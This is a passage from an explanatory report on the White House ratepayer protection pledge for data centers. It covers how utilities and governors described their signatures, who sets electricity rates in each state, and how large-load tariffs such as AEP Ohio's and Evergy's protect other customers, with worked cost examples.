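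The missing definition may matter most, because several signatories used weaker wording than the pledge. PPL's chief executive said that data centers should pay "their fair share" of infrastructure costs, and the Minnesota Rural Electric Association supports policies that make large users pay "their share". A fair share can be much less than the full cost. In the earlier example of averaged costs, the data center used a fifth of the electricity and paid a fifth of the cost, which many people would call fair, but every household paid $40 more.

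### How the utilities described their own signatures

Most of the utilities that commented presented their signature as confirmation of something they already did.

| Signatory | How it described signing | Existing measures it cited |
|---|---|---|
| American Electric Power | Reinforces its commitment to affordable and reliable power | Agreements with large customers |
| PPL | Consistent with its approach to growth | Approved rates in Pennsylvania and Kentucky |
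| Tennessee Valley Authority | Strengthens its commitment to affordable and reliable power | None |
| OGE Energy | Reaffirms its commitment to protect customers from added costs | A proposed rate in Oklahoma |
| Indiana Michigan Power | Reaffirms the approach it is already taking | None |
| Tri-County Electric Cooperative | Reaffirms principles that have guided it for years | None |

None of the utilities announced a new rate, a target or a date as a result of signing. The Tennessee Valley Authority came closest to implying a change when it used the word "strengthening", but its statement didn't describe one.

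Several utilities also described the pledge as a promise by other companies. American Electric Power, or AEP (2026), said the pledge its operating companies had signed "calls on data centers to" do five things. AEP expects its own agreements with large customers to offset up to $16 billion of existing customers' costs over 20 years, but it did not attribute any of this to the pledge. Its subsidiary Public Service Company of Oklahoma said that "participating companies", plainly meaning its customers, commit to paying for generation and upgrades, as Cooper (2026) reported in *PSO supports Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

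Other AEP subsidiaries came closer to making a promise of their own. Kentucky Power (2026) rewrote the pledge as a list of principles for a utility, including that large customers should make long-term financial commitments for the power they request. It left out backup generators and any duty to bring new power supply. In *SWEPCO Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, Mattison (2026), president of Southwestern Electric Power Company, wrote, "Our commitment is that large customers should pay the costs needed to serve them." The company, which serves parts of Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas, knew of only one announced data center in its territory, so its promise is mostly about the future. In *Appalachian Power pledges to protect customers as energy demand grows*, Abraham (2026) of Appalachian Power cited the special rates for large users that the company had already pushed for.

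The largest companies were vaguer. Duke Energy's chief executive, Harry Sideris, thanked Trump for bringing industries together while "protecting energy customers", but made no promise. Southern Company's Chris Womack said that growth should protect "rate stability and reliability". Local coverage turned this into a promise that ordinary consumers would not bear the cost of new data centers, according to Yaffee. Womack's quoted remarks do not go that far, because a company can keep its rates stable and still have households pay for part of a data center if other costs fall at the same time.

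The cooperatives agreed that data centers should pay, but they added a condition. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) is on the White House list, though its statement never mentions signing. *Matheson Applauds President Trump's Focus on Keeping Electricity Reliable and Affordable* says that developers must cover all the costs of their projects, which is as strong as anything in the pledge, and that each cooperative must remain free to decide whether to serve a data center and on what terms. That freedom could protect members better than any rate, since a cooperative that turns down a risky project has no project costs to shift to them. But it also means NRECA was not offering the White House a uniform standard for its members.

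### Does the signature add anything?

One reading is that the pledge adds nothing. The utilities said they were already doing what it asks, and nothing happens to them if they stop. Critics with little else in common agreed on this. In the libertarian Cato Institute's *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says* (2026), Cato analyst Fisher says the pledge draws welcome attention to cost shifting but is unlikely to change how utilities or regulators behave. Lena Moffitt, who runs a climate advocacy group, said the pledge has "no teeth and no consequences" in Evergreen Action's *Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026).

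The White House's July announcement also listed a freeze on Southern Company's base rates in Georgia among the ways the pledge was "already delivering real relief". According to the Edison Electric Institute, Georgia regulators had approved a multi-year freeze the previous year, months before anyone signed the pledge.

On the other reading, the signatures put a standard on the public record. Danielle Russo of SAFE, an energy security group, argued that adding utilities and governors made the pledge "more realistic" because ratepayer protection works only if the parties who shape rates are committed to it. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer Protection Reality Part 1* similarly calls the March version a "constructive signpost" for people negotiating actual rules, although that version changed no policy directly. Latitude Media wrote that the pledge might encourage states and utilities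 that had fallen behind.

If a utility that signed the pledge asks its commission to spread the cost of a data center's power plant over all customers, a consumer advocate can quote the company's announcement against it. Technology companies that signed have already faced similar criticism. Boak and Daly of the Associated Press quoted Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network in California, who said that these companies were also opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises".

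In June, OGE Energy's utility OG&E asked Oklahoma regulators to approve a rate that would make data centers pay connection costs and other charges, according to Oklahoma Business Voice's *OG&E proposes large load tariff aimed at protecting existing customers* (2026). The rate was still a proposal when OGE Energy signed the pledge in July, and the company described its commitment to customers "as outlined in" that proposal. This gives critics an especially clear standard to compare against if OG&E later settles for weaker terms.

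Signing the pledge probably adds least where regulators have already approved strict rates for data centers, and most where a utility has no special rate for them yet. In July, the Edison Electric Institute counted 24 states that had adopted what it calls fair share agreements, with decisions pending in six more. In the other 20, investor-owned utilities that signed may not yet have rates that reflect their promise. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* that legislatures, commissions and governors now have to turn such broad commitments into rules.

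Until they do, the pledge will be most useful against a flagrant breach, such as a utility asking households to pay for a plant it built for one data center. It will help much less in the usual dispute over whether a data center should pay 60 or 80 percent of a new substation. A utility accused of breaking its word in such a dispute could answer that it had done everything possible in its position, and nothing in the pledge would prove it wrong.

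## How do the utilities' promises fit with those of the data center companies and the governors?

The three groups depend on each other. A data center company can offer to pay its full costs, but its utility has to propose a price that covers them, and a state commission usually has to approve that price. The utilities and 23 governors, all Republicans, added their signatures in July. No commission signed, and in about half of the 23 states somebody other than the governor chooses most of the commissioners.

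### One purchase, three decisions

Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, involves all three parties. Meta buys the power, Entergy, the local utility, supplies it and proposes what to charge, and the state decides what Entergy may build and which costs it may recover from customers. Trump named Meta's president, Entergy's chief executive and Governor Jeff Landry among his guests on 23 July, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA, 7.23.26* (2026). Meta, Entergy and Landry had all signed the pledge, but the Louisiana Public Service Commission, whose five elected members make those decisions for the state, had not.

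In a purchase like this, the company usually starts by telling the utility how much power it wants and by when. The utility works out which plants and lines it would have to add. The two then agree on a contract, or the company accepts a published rate, and the utility takes the terms to its commission. The commission hears objections and approves, changes or rejects the terms. The utility then bills the data center, and everyone else, at the approved rates.

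In March, only buyers of electricity had made promises. A few days before the expansion, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities* that hyperscalers do not set retail rates. Even a buyer willing to pay more can't change those rates alone, because a regulated utility may normally charge only what its commission has approved. In the earlier example of averaged rates, each household would still pay $40 more even if the data center paid every bill in full.

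A utility that signs can help close this gap by proposing a rate that collects the full cost of serving a data center, whether or not the data center asks for one. The state can approve that rate, or a commission can order one if the utility doesn't propose it. Jeff Dennis, who heads the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that adding utilities and governors made "a meaningful difference" because it could prompt action by the institutions with the authority to enforce the idea.

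Dennis was less sure about the promise to bring new power supply. Utilities disagree about whether a customer may buy its own power on the market, and in much of the country the local utility has a monopoly on selling it. In those areas, a data center that wants to buy from an independent plant may need the utility's cooperation or a change in state law. The utility earns its profit on what it builds itself, so it has a reason to offer its own plant instead. It could still claim to have kept the pledge, as long as the data center paid for that plant.

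Trump described a simpler arrangement, telling the technology companies in his audience that they were "essentially becoming a utility", with their own power plants and surplus electricity for the grid. If every data center did this, utilities and governors would have much less to promise, but most still buy their power from the local utility.

### When the builder and the tenant are different companies

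The White House gives all its data center signatories the same label, though they are in different businesses. Hyperscalers such as Google and Microsoft build many of the data centers they use and lease others. Developers such as Equinix, Digital Realty and QTS build data centers for other companies to occupy. Others, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, rent out computing power, often from buildings they don't own.

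One data center can involve several signatories. OpenAI rents computing power from CoreWeave, which leases space from Core Scientific. All three signed the pledge, but only one of them needs to pay the utility, and the White House has not said which one must do so under the pledge.

The wording of the White House text also doesn't settle who is responsible when a developer owns a data center and a hyperscaler fills it with computers. Companies promise to supply "their new energy demands" and to pay for upgrades that serve "their data centers", which is clear enough when a company builds a data center and runs its own computers there. When the owner and the tenant are different companies, the demand for power is arguably the tenant's, while the building that needs a new substation is the developer's, so each could claim that the other is responsible.

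It matters little to households whether the developer or its tenant pays for the electric service, as long as one of them does. The utility bills whoever signed the service contract. If that is the developer, it normally passes the cost on to the tenant through the lease. Households are at risk if the tenant leaves before the utility has recovered its investment.

Suppose a developer signs a 15-year contract with the invented utility to cover the billion-dollar plant and lines, then leases the building to a hyperscaler for 10 years. The hyperscaler pays everything it owes and moves out on time. By then the utility has recovered 300 million dollars of its investment, so the annual cost has fallen from 100 million dollars to 79 million. The developer still owes about 374 million dollars over the remaining five years, with no rent coming in. Developers often create a separate company for each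 site, and that company may own little besides an empty building. If the company goes bankrupt, the utility can't count on its parent to pay, and other customers may have to cover the loss.

In this case, the hyperscaler would have kept its promise, at least by its own reading. To protect households, the utility would need collateral from the developer, a guarantee from the developer's parent company, or a contract that also binds the tenant. The developers' signatures make it harder for a parent company to walk away quietly, but they don't create a debt the utility can collect.

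The pledges also leave a gap when only the tenant or only the developer has signed. Anthropic and Apple are not on the White House list, but either could rent space from a developer that is. A hyperscaler on the list could also rent from a developer that isn't.

### The 23 governors

The table groups the signing governors by how their states choose utility commissioners. Their names come from the White House text. Ballotpedia's *Nine states are holding public utility commission elections this year* (2026) identifies the states with elected commissions, and the Platte Institute's *who are the commissioners and how are they chosen?* describes some of the less common arrangements.

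| Who chooses the commissioners | Governors who signed |
|---|---|
| Voters | Kay Ivey (Alabama), Brian Kemp (Georgia), Jeff Landry (Louisiana), Tate Reeves (Mississippi), Greg Gianforte (Montana), Jim Pillen (Nebraska), Kelly Armstrong (North Dakota), Kevin Stitt (Oklahoma), Larry Rhoden (South Dakota) |
| The governor | Mike Dunleavy (Alaska), Sarah Sanders (Arkansas), Brad Little (Idaho), Mike Braun (Indiana), Kim Reynolds (Iowa), Mike Kehoe (Missouri), Joe Lombardo (Nevada), Mike DeWine (Ohio), Greg Abbott (Texas), Spencer Cox (Utah), Patrick Morrisey (West Virginia), Mark Gordon (Wyoming) |
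| The legislature | Henry McMaster (South Carolina) |
| The governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers | Bill Lee (Tennessee) |

Three Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont, "declined to sign", according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026), which gave no reasons. Although DeSantis did not sign, he had already approved a law in May, two months before the other governors made their voluntary promise. He said the law would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

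A governor's commitment may also be short-lived. Kemp and DeWine, for example, leave office in January 2027 because of term limits, and nothing in the pledge commits their successors.

### Did the White House invite Democrats?

Spokespeople for two Democratic governors, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland, told NOTUS that the White House had not invited them to sign. Guillén also reported complaints from Democratic governors more generally that there had been no outreach.

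The White House does not appear to have answered them. Its spokeswoman Taylor Rogers said Trump was extending the pledge so that "everyone involved in building and powering data centers" would cover their own costs, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump expanding pledge to keep AI data centers from costing Americans more*. She did not say how the White House chose which governors to approach. Earlier in July, an unnamed White House official told Plautz and colleagues that more parties "also want to sign it", which suggests that signatories came forward on their own. But 23 of the 26 Republican governors signed and no Democrats did, which would be surprising unless the White House had contacted mainly Republicans.

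Disagreement over the substance is a less likely explanation. In January, the governors of every state in PJM, including Shapiro and Moore, signed a statement of principles with the Trump administration, according to CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill*. The agreement aimed for more than $15 billion of new power plants and a cap on what existing plants could earn in PJM's capacity market, an auction that pays plants to be available in a future year. According to the EPA, it also required data centers to pay for plants built on their behalf, whether or not they used them. This is close to the pledge's terms. Democratic governors were already pressing data centers to cover their own costs when the technology companies signed the pledge in March, according to Tomich and Plautz (2026) in *Trump's data center pledge echoes efforts by Dem governors*.

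Relations between Trump and the governors worsened in February. He refused to invite Moore and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, to a White House meeting, and the national governors' association withdrew from the event, according to PBS News' *Governors group skips White House meeting*.

A similar dispute arose in Kentucky within a week of the July signing. The administration announced a $100 billion data center campus on federal land there, backed by NextEra and the investor Brookfield. Camacho (2026) reported in *‘I was not briefed’* that Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, complained that nobody had briefed him on the project's scope or power demand. The Department of Energy replied that it had notified his office twice. Beshear acknowledged receiving notice of an announcement but said the companies had never discussed the project with him. He also told Camacho that no data center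 would come to Kentucky "unless you're paying for all your own power", a condition at least as strict as the pledge.

### What a governor can do about rates

Commissions, not governors, set electricity rates. Choosing commissioners gives a governor less control than States Newsroom implied when it wrote that some governors "manage" these commissions, because commissioners serve fixed terms and decide cases on the evidence before them. In Texas, the governor appoints commissioners to six-year terms, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Public Utility Commission*. A governor who wants a commission that will make data centers pay may therefore have to wait years for enough seats to open.

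Beshear has more influence over his state's utility regulators than several of the governors who signed. He appointed the head of Kentucky's commission, Angie Hatton, whose current term runs until July 2029, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Meet the Commissioners*. In Louisiana, where Landry signed, voters elect the commissioners. Voters also elect them in Kemp's state, Georgia, where they chose two Democrats in November 2025 and cut the Republican majority to 3–2.

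In Tennessee, Lee appoints two of the seven commissioners and has a say in a third. But the Tennessee Valley Authority supplies nearly all of the state's power, and no state commission sets its rates. Nebraska's elected commission doesn't set electricity rates either, because the state's public power districts and cooperatives set their own. Pillen can ask them to charge data centers more, but he cannot appoint a regulator to require it.

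Governors have more direct power when they sign laws, as in Florida and Missouri. After Kehoe signed the pledge, state leaders pointed out in a press release that Missouri already had a law with the same aim, SB 4 (*New White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge Mirrors Missouri's Landmark SB 4*, The Missouri Times, 2026). In Pennsylvania, Shapiro signed a budget deal in July that requires data centers to report their energy and water use, according to Camacho. The reporting requirement doesn't change rates, but it could help regulators trace who caused which costs.

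A governor can also issue orders. In August, Beshear directed Kentucky's regulators to make sure residents do not pay more for electricity because of data centers. The order adds pressure on the regulators, but they still have to work out what each customer owes.

Other orders affect whether data centers get built at all. In September, two months after signing the pledge, Abbott froze environmental permits for data centers in Texas until the grid operator audits every one waiting to connect. Heatmap News' *Should You Trust a Politician's Pivot on Data Centers?* (2026) contrasted the freeze with his enthusiasm a year earlier, when he announced a $40 billion investment by Google. Moore, who says he was never asked to sign, was also slowing projects in Maryland by the fall. In September, he tied state incentives for large projects to a new review and said he would ask lawmakers to repeal a tax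 exemption for data centers.

Trump instead asked the governors mostly to persuade people to accept data centers, telling his audience at the EPA, "You have to convince your community." Four governors spoke at the event. Landry credited Meta's project with large bonuses for teachers in Richland Parish and with saving Louisiana $2.6 billion, but he did not say what period the savings covered or how the figure was calculated.

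Most governors who described the pledge talked about what companies would do. In the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), Landry said it "demands that tech companies cover" the cost of power plants and infrastructure. The Nebraska governor's office wrote in *Gov. Pillen Joins White House Roundtable to Highlight Ratepayer Protections* that it "obligates developers" to cover all of the cost. Idaho's Little came closer to describing a policy of his own. In his office's *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House* (2026), he listed three priorities for the state, including that energy-intensive projects should pay for the plants and transmission lines they require, but he did not propose a law or rule to require this.

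Each group is relying on another. Data center companies promised to negotiate rates with utilities and states, while several utilities and most governors described the pledge as a promise by data centers. Turning those promises into the amounts customers are billed is usually a commissioner's job.

### Have state regulators made a commitment?

The White House says that state regulators have now made commitments, but its list includes no state utility commission. The EPA wrote that the expansion extended the pledge's obligations to "the States that regulate both" utilities and developers, and SAFE went further, saying it included "state regulators". Both seem to treat governors as speaking for their states' utility commissions.

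A commission would have good reason not to sign. It decides a rate case somewhat as a court would, after hearing the utility, the data center companies and the consumer advocate. If it promised one of them an outcome beforehand, the losing side could argue on appeal that the commission had prejudged the case.

The White House claim is closest to the truth for cooperatives and public power utilities, and weakest for investor-owned utilities. Where the board of a cooperative or public power utility sets its own rates, the seller and the regulator are the same body, so its signature covers both roles.

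The EPA included state legislators in the expansion, but neither it nor the White House has named any. Legislators could matter in Virginia and South Carolina, where the legislature chooses the utility commissioners.

### Where the utility signed and the governor didn't

Many large utilities that signed operate in states whose governors did not.

| State | Utility that signed | Governor | Did the governor sign? | Who chooses the commissioners |
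|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Georgia Power | Brian Kemp (R) | Yes | Voters |
| Louisiana | Entergy | Jeff Landry (R) | Yes | Voters |
| Ohio | AEP Ohio | Mike DeWine (R) | Yes | The governor, after a nominating council screens candidates |
| Virginia | Dominion Energy | Abigail Spanberger (D) | No | The legislature |
| California | Pacific Gas and Electric | Gavin Newsom (D) | No | The governor |
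| Illinois | Exelon | JB Pritzker (D) | No | The governor |
| Florida | NextEra Energy | Ron DeSantis (R) | No | The governor |

A governor's signature does not change what the utility promised or its legal duties. Dominion in Virginia and Georgia Power must both charge the rates their state commissions approve.

How a state chooses its utility commissioners affects who can be criticized for breaking a promise. If Ohio's commission spread the cost of a data center over all customers, a consumer advocate could remind Governor DeWine that he had signed the pledge and appointed the commissioners. In Georgia, an advocate could quote Governor Kemp's promise, but Kemp could answer that voters had chosen the commission. At the July event, Trump congratulated both Kemp and Georgia Power on the company's freeze on base rates, though the elected commission had approved it.

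Virginia's legislators choose its utility commissioners, so Governor Spanberger's signature would have added little there. Governors Newsom and Pritzker, who are not among the signers, appoint their states' commissioners and so have more influence over rates than Kemp or Landry.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. Governor Abbott signed for Texas, but Austin's city-owned utility, which bills residents at rates the city council sets, did not.

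A company's pledge can cover both states whose governors signed and states whose governors did not. Duke Energy, for example, signed once for its utilities in six states. The governors of Indiana, Ohio and South Carolina also signed, but those of North Carolina, Florida and Kentucky did not. Duke could propose the same terms for data centers in all six states, but each state's commission would decide separately whether to approve them.

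## Were utilities already charging data centers the way the pledge asks?

Some of the largest utilities were already doing part of what the pledge asks. AEP Ohio's special terms for data centers took effect on 23 July 2025, exactly a year before Trump presented the utilities' signatures. Indiana regulators had approved similar terms for Indiana Michigan Power in February 2025. Both companies, which later signed the pledge, already required new data centers to sign long contracts with fees for leaving early. But AEP Ohio's terms cover less than the pledge because they do not require a data center to bring new power supply.

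The White House also credited the pledge with billions of dollars in savings for customers. Most of those savings come from deals that utilities had already made.

### The terms of a large-load tariff

Large-load tariffs mainly address the risk that a customer will use less power than it requested or leave before the utility has recovered its investment.

AEP Ohio (2026) publishes its terms in a tariff book. Evergy's *Large Load Power Service* (2025) sets out the terms for central Kansas, where Evergy is the investor-owned utility. Both utilities measure a customer's size by how much power it can draw at one moment, in megawatts (MW).

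| Term | Purpose | AEP Ohio | Evergy, central Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Decides who must accept the terms | Data centers above 25 MW | Any new customer of 75 MW or more |
| Contract length | Gives the utility time to recover its investment | Up to 4 years of growth, then 8 years | Up to 5 years of growth, then 12 years |
| Minimum charge | Makes the customer pay for power it reserved but did not use | 85 percent of the reserved amount for the largest customers | 80 percent of the reserved amount |
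| Collateral | Covers unpaid bills if the customer fails | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, with an exemption for strong credit | Two years of minimum bills, with discounts for good credit |
| Exit fee | Replaces income the utility loses when a customer leaves early | Three years of minimum charges, and only after five years at full size | All remaining minimum bills, or one year's if that is more |
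| Payment for upgrades | Keeps construction costs away from other customers | Equipment built for that customer | Equipment built solely for that customer |

Indiana Michigan Power's terms are similar. Utility Dive reported that they apply to sites of at least 70 MW, or to companies with 150 MW in total, and that contracts run for at least 12 years after a growth period of up to five years. After the first five years, a customer may cut its reserved power by up to 20 percent without a fee if it gives 42 months' notice. Larger cuts require an exit fee and a review by the state commission. The company had good reason to want firm commitments because it expected peak demand in Indiana to rise from 2,800 MW to more than 7,000 MW by 2030.

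A low threshold covers more data centers, but a developer could try to stay under it by dividing a campus into small pieces. AEP Ohio prevents this by counting all new data centers at one location together. It also requires smaller data centers to pay for a smaller share of the power they reserve. The share is about 60 percent for a data center just above 25 MW and rises with size to 85 percent at roughly 117 MW.

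Customers rarely need all their power on the first day, so both utilities allow a growth period. AEP Ohio's customers must reserve at least half of their final amount in the first year and 90 percent by the fourth. Until they reach the final amount, the minimum charge applies to the smaller amounts.

AEP Ohio also asks for a separate construction agreement before it connects a data center. A customer that cancels its project or delays it by more than 12 months must reimburse all the construction costs, according to *Data Center Tariff*, AEP Ohio's web page for applicants. That obligation ends when the project is complete.

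### A data center that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 200

Suppose a data center has finished its growth period in AEP Ohio's territory. It has reserved 500 MW but never draws more than 200. Customers in Ohio can choose who supplies their electricity, so AEP Ohio's tariff is mainly about delivery. A data center this large would probably connect directly to high-voltage lines, for which the company charges $6.74 per kilowatt each month. (A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts.)

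Under the 85 percent minimum, AEP Ohio bills the data center for 425 MW. The table compares this with other possible rules at the same price.

| Rule | Power billed | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum, so it pays for what it uses | 200 MW | $1.35 million |
| 60 percent minimum, as for AEP Ohio's older data centers | 300 MW | $2.02 million |
| 75 percent minimum, which technology companies proposed in 2024 | 375 MW | $2.53 million |
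| 85 percent minimum, the current rule | 425 MW | $2.86 million |
| 100 percent minimum | 500 MW | $3.37 million |

The data center pays more than twice what it would owe for its actual use. But AEP Ohio collects nothing for the last 75 MW, which would have brought in about $6.1 million a year. If the utility sized its lines for 500 MW, other customers may have to make up that amount.

The true shortfall could be larger or smaller, because the $6.74 price reflects the average cost of transmission for large customers, and the lines for one data center may cost far more or far less.

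If a data center never opens, AEP Ohio bills it for the full 500 MW throughout the initial contract, unless the two sides agree otherwise. This rule is stricter than the one for a data center that opens and runs half empty. It comes close to the 100 percent minimum that would have fully protected households in the earlier example of the billion-dollar plant, but it covers only delivery.

In central Kansas, Evergy both supplies and delivers the power, so the minimum charge is much larger. The same data center would pay for 400 MW, or about $103 million a year in demand charges, the part of the bill that depends on peak use. Charges for the 100 MW that Evergy could not bill would have added $26 million. The data center would also pay less than a cent per kilowatt-hour, before adjustments, for the energy it used.

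### What if it leaves early?

The Ohio data center's contract lasts 12 years if the data center takes all four years to grow. At current prices, the minimum transmission charges over that time total about $373 million.

If the data center closes after six years, it still owes the minimum charges for the remaining six, or about $206 million. It can end the contract early only after the ninth year, by paying an exit fee of three years of minimum charges, or $103 million, which is the same amount it would have paid by staying to the end. It could reduce the bill by asking AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its reserved power to another data center, as long as other customers don't end up paying for abandoned equipment.

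These sums protect households only if the customer or its backer can pay them. A customer with high credit ratings and enough cash doesn't have to provide collateral. Any other customer, such as a company that a developer created for a single site, must provide a guarantee from a financially strong parent company, a bank's letter of credit, or cash. In this example, the collateral would have to cover about $186 million when the customer signs.

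That protection shrinks quickly, however. Each year the customer pays on time, the required collateral falls by a year's minimum charges. By the end of the sixth year, only about $20 million in collateral would be left to cover the $206 million still owed, and by the end of the seventh, no collateral would be left. AEP Ohio may reassess the requirement if the customer's finances worsen, but a failing company may be unable to find a bank willing to help it provide more collateral.

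Evergy's collateral does not decrease automatically in this way, but Evergy may consider lowering it after five years of large-scale operation. The collateral equals two years of minimum bills, or about $207 million in demand charges for the 500 MW data center, though a customer with excellent credit would have to provide only about $83 million. If the data center left with five years remaining, its exit fee would be about $517 million, less whatever Evergy could recover by other means. Evergy would set that money aside until the next rate case, so households wouldn't receive it immediately.

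Neither contract lasts as long as a typical power line, so the utility may not recover its full investment even if the customer stays for the whole term. After the initial term, an AEP Ohio customer can leave without a fee if it gives three years' notice.

### Stricter terms at the same price

The pledge asks data centers to negotiate separate rates. AEP Ohio's tariff has separate terms for data centers, but they pay mostly the same price per kilowatt as other large businesses. A data center on high-voltage lines pays $6.74 per kilowatt, the same as a factory. Data centers on lower-voltage lines pay the same local delivery charges as ordinary businesses.

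One exception is a supplementary charge of $20,000 a month for new data centers on high-voltage lines, about 0.7% of a monthly transmission bill of $2.86 million. WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026) reports that state regulators added a minimum customer charge in April 2026, which is probably the same charge.

A minimum charge ensures that a data center pays for most of the capacity it reserves, but the rate may still be too low to cover the cost of serving it. Even a 100 percent minimum would not stop costs from shifting to other customers when rates are based on an average of old and new costs.

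Indiana Michigan Power's settlement left the question of how to divide costs between data centers and other customers to future proceedings, Utility Dive reported. The company nevertheless said that existing customers would not bear the cost of grid upgrades for large users. Whether that proves true depends largely on those proceedings.

Evergy's tariff addresses the price more directly. According to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves large load rate plan with consumer protections* (2025), its rates are meant to cover the additional cost of serving large customers. But a data center still pays in full only for upgrades that serve it alone. The regional grid operator divides the cost of upgrades to the shared transmission network under federal rules, roughly according to who benefits. The pledge asks data centers to pay for network upgrades too, which a state tariff alone cannot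 ensure.

Evergy's terms met stronger objections in Missouri. Axios' *Kansas passes new energy rules for data centers, other big consumers* (2025) reports that Missouri regulators filed a brief in November 2025 saying a proposed agreement would "subsidize" big users and that its supporters had "grossly overstated" the protection for other customers. Google called that position "alarmist". The brief probably came from the commission's staff, because the commissioners approved a tariff about a week later with the support of most parties (KCUR, 2025). Experts can therefore still disagree about whether data centers cover their costs under an approved tariff.

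Neither AEP Ohio's tariff nor Evergy's requires data centers to bring new power plants, train local workers or lend their backup generators to the grid, all of which the pledge asks for. Ohio's rules are also easier on older data centers, which keep the 60 percent minimum. Some of them can still lower their transmission bills by using less power during the few hours when demand peaks, an option AEP Ohio has closed to new data centers.

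### Who wanted the stricter terms?

In Ohio, the technology companies that signed the pledge in March 2026 had earlier opposed the terms AEP Ohio now uses. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center business and others filed their own settlement in October 2024, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025). They offered to pay for at least 75 percent of the power they said they would use, the American Public Power Association reported. AEP Ohio objected that their proposal left out important protections for customers.

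The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, sided with the utility. Its *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto residential bills, and also names Meta among the opponents. In July 2025 the commission adopted the settlement that AEP Ohio, the advocate and the commission's staff supported.

In the 500 MW example, the two minimums differ by about $4 million a year for one data center. AEP Ohio also had unusual bargaining power because it had stopped signing new data center agreements in central Ohio while the commission considered the rules, according to WYSU (2025). The commission told it to lift that moratorium as soon as possible.

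Elsewhere the technology companies were more cooperative. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the Indiana settlement, and Google joined the unanimous one in Kansas. They may have found those terms easier to accept, or preferred clear rules to a long dispute. Kansas regulators acknowledged trying to keep their terms competitive with other states' so that data centers would still come. Such competition is a reason to expect states to adopt similar terms, and it may discourage any one state from asking for much more.

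### How common are these tariffs?

In July 2026, Latitude Media counted 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed large-load tariffs, including subsidiaries of AEP, NextEra, Duke and Southern. It found that the pledge largely reflects terms already in those tariffs. Because the count includes proposals, fewer than 25 of the utilities may have had such a tariff in force.

Even if all 25 had signed the pledge, they would be only about a tenth of the roughly 255 utilities on the November list. That share understates their importance, because they include some of the country's largest electric companies, while most of the signatories are local cooperatives. Many of those cooperatives may never receive a request from a large data center. For those that do, the pledge could be their first public position on how to charge one.

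*Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a sharp increase in active and proposed large-load tariffs since early 2025. The average size threshold had also risen sharply, which lets more mid-sized data centers avoid the special terms. Households have therefore gained somewhat less protection than the growing number of tariffs suggests.

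Contract terms also vary between utilities. The National Law Review reported that Michigan regulators approved 15-year contracts for Consumers Energy's data center customers, with an 80 percent minimum charge and collateral equal to half of the exit fee. Consumers Energy does not accept a parent company's guarantee as collateral, while AEP Ohio does if the parent is financially strong enough. A data center company would therefore have to adapt its standard contract from state to state.

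The utilities' trade group, the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), made the same point the day the technology companies signed in March, saying its industry already had "a strong record" of responsible agreements with technology companies. EEI had an interest in saying so, but the Ohio, Indiana and Kansas tariffs support at least part of the claim.

### The savings the White House credited to the pledge

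The White House published its list of savings on the day Trump announced the utilities' signatures, so those signatures can hardly have produced the savings. According to Latitude Media, the deals between utilities and hyperscalers that promised long-term savings all came before the technology companies signed the pledge in March.

| Deal | Date | Claimed benefit | Period | Conditions or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
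| DTE Energy with Google and Oracle, Michigan | Before the pledge, according to Latitude Media | Billions of dollars, including $1.7 billion from Google's contract | 20 years for Google's contract | DTE's pause in rate requests depends on both data centers opening |
| NiSource with Amazon and Alphabet, Indiana | Before the pledge, according to Latitude Media | At least $1.4 billion | 15 years | The White House gave none |
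| Southern Company's rate freeze, Georgia | July 2025 | More than $1.7 billion, and over $100 a year for a typical household | The White House gave none for the total | Southern attributes it to growth in data centers and manufacturing |
| Entergy with Amazon, Mississippi | Before the pledge, according to Latitude Media | About $2 billion | The White House gave none | Amazon pays for new transmission |
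| Alliant Energy with QTS and other developers, Wisconsin | The White House gave none | A five-year rate freeze, with no dollar figure | Five years | The companies cover all the energy and infrastructure costs of their data centers |

Latitude Media's finding may not cover Alliant, because QTS is a developer and the White House gave no sum for its deal. Some further evidence for Entergy Mississippi comes from a podcast that EEI was already promoting on the day of the March signing. The podcast was about how customers benefit from such agreements, and its guests were the utility's chief executive and an Amazon energy executive.

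The White House did not say who calculated any of these figures. The $1.7 billion from Google's contract is DTE's own forecast. It may be right, but it depends on assumptions about how much power the data center will use and what DTE would have spent without it.

Forecasts of "savings" can also mislead, because they usually compare future bills with what those bills would have been without the data center, not with today's bills. A household could receive its full share of the savings and still pay more each year if its share of the utility's other costs rises by more.

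Spread evenly over 20 years, DTE's $1.7 billion is $85 million a year. By comparison, Michigan regulators had approved nearly $500 million in increases for DTE since 2025, and the company asked for another $500 million in 2026, according to Latitude Media. DTE promised not to request a further increase until at least 2028, provided that Google and Oracle both get their data centers running. If either project stalls, customers could lose the pause in rate requests and some of the savings.

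AEP expects $16 billion in offsets, but that total covers only its utilities that own both power plants and wires, so it excludes AEP Ohio, the AEP company with the best-documented data center tariff.

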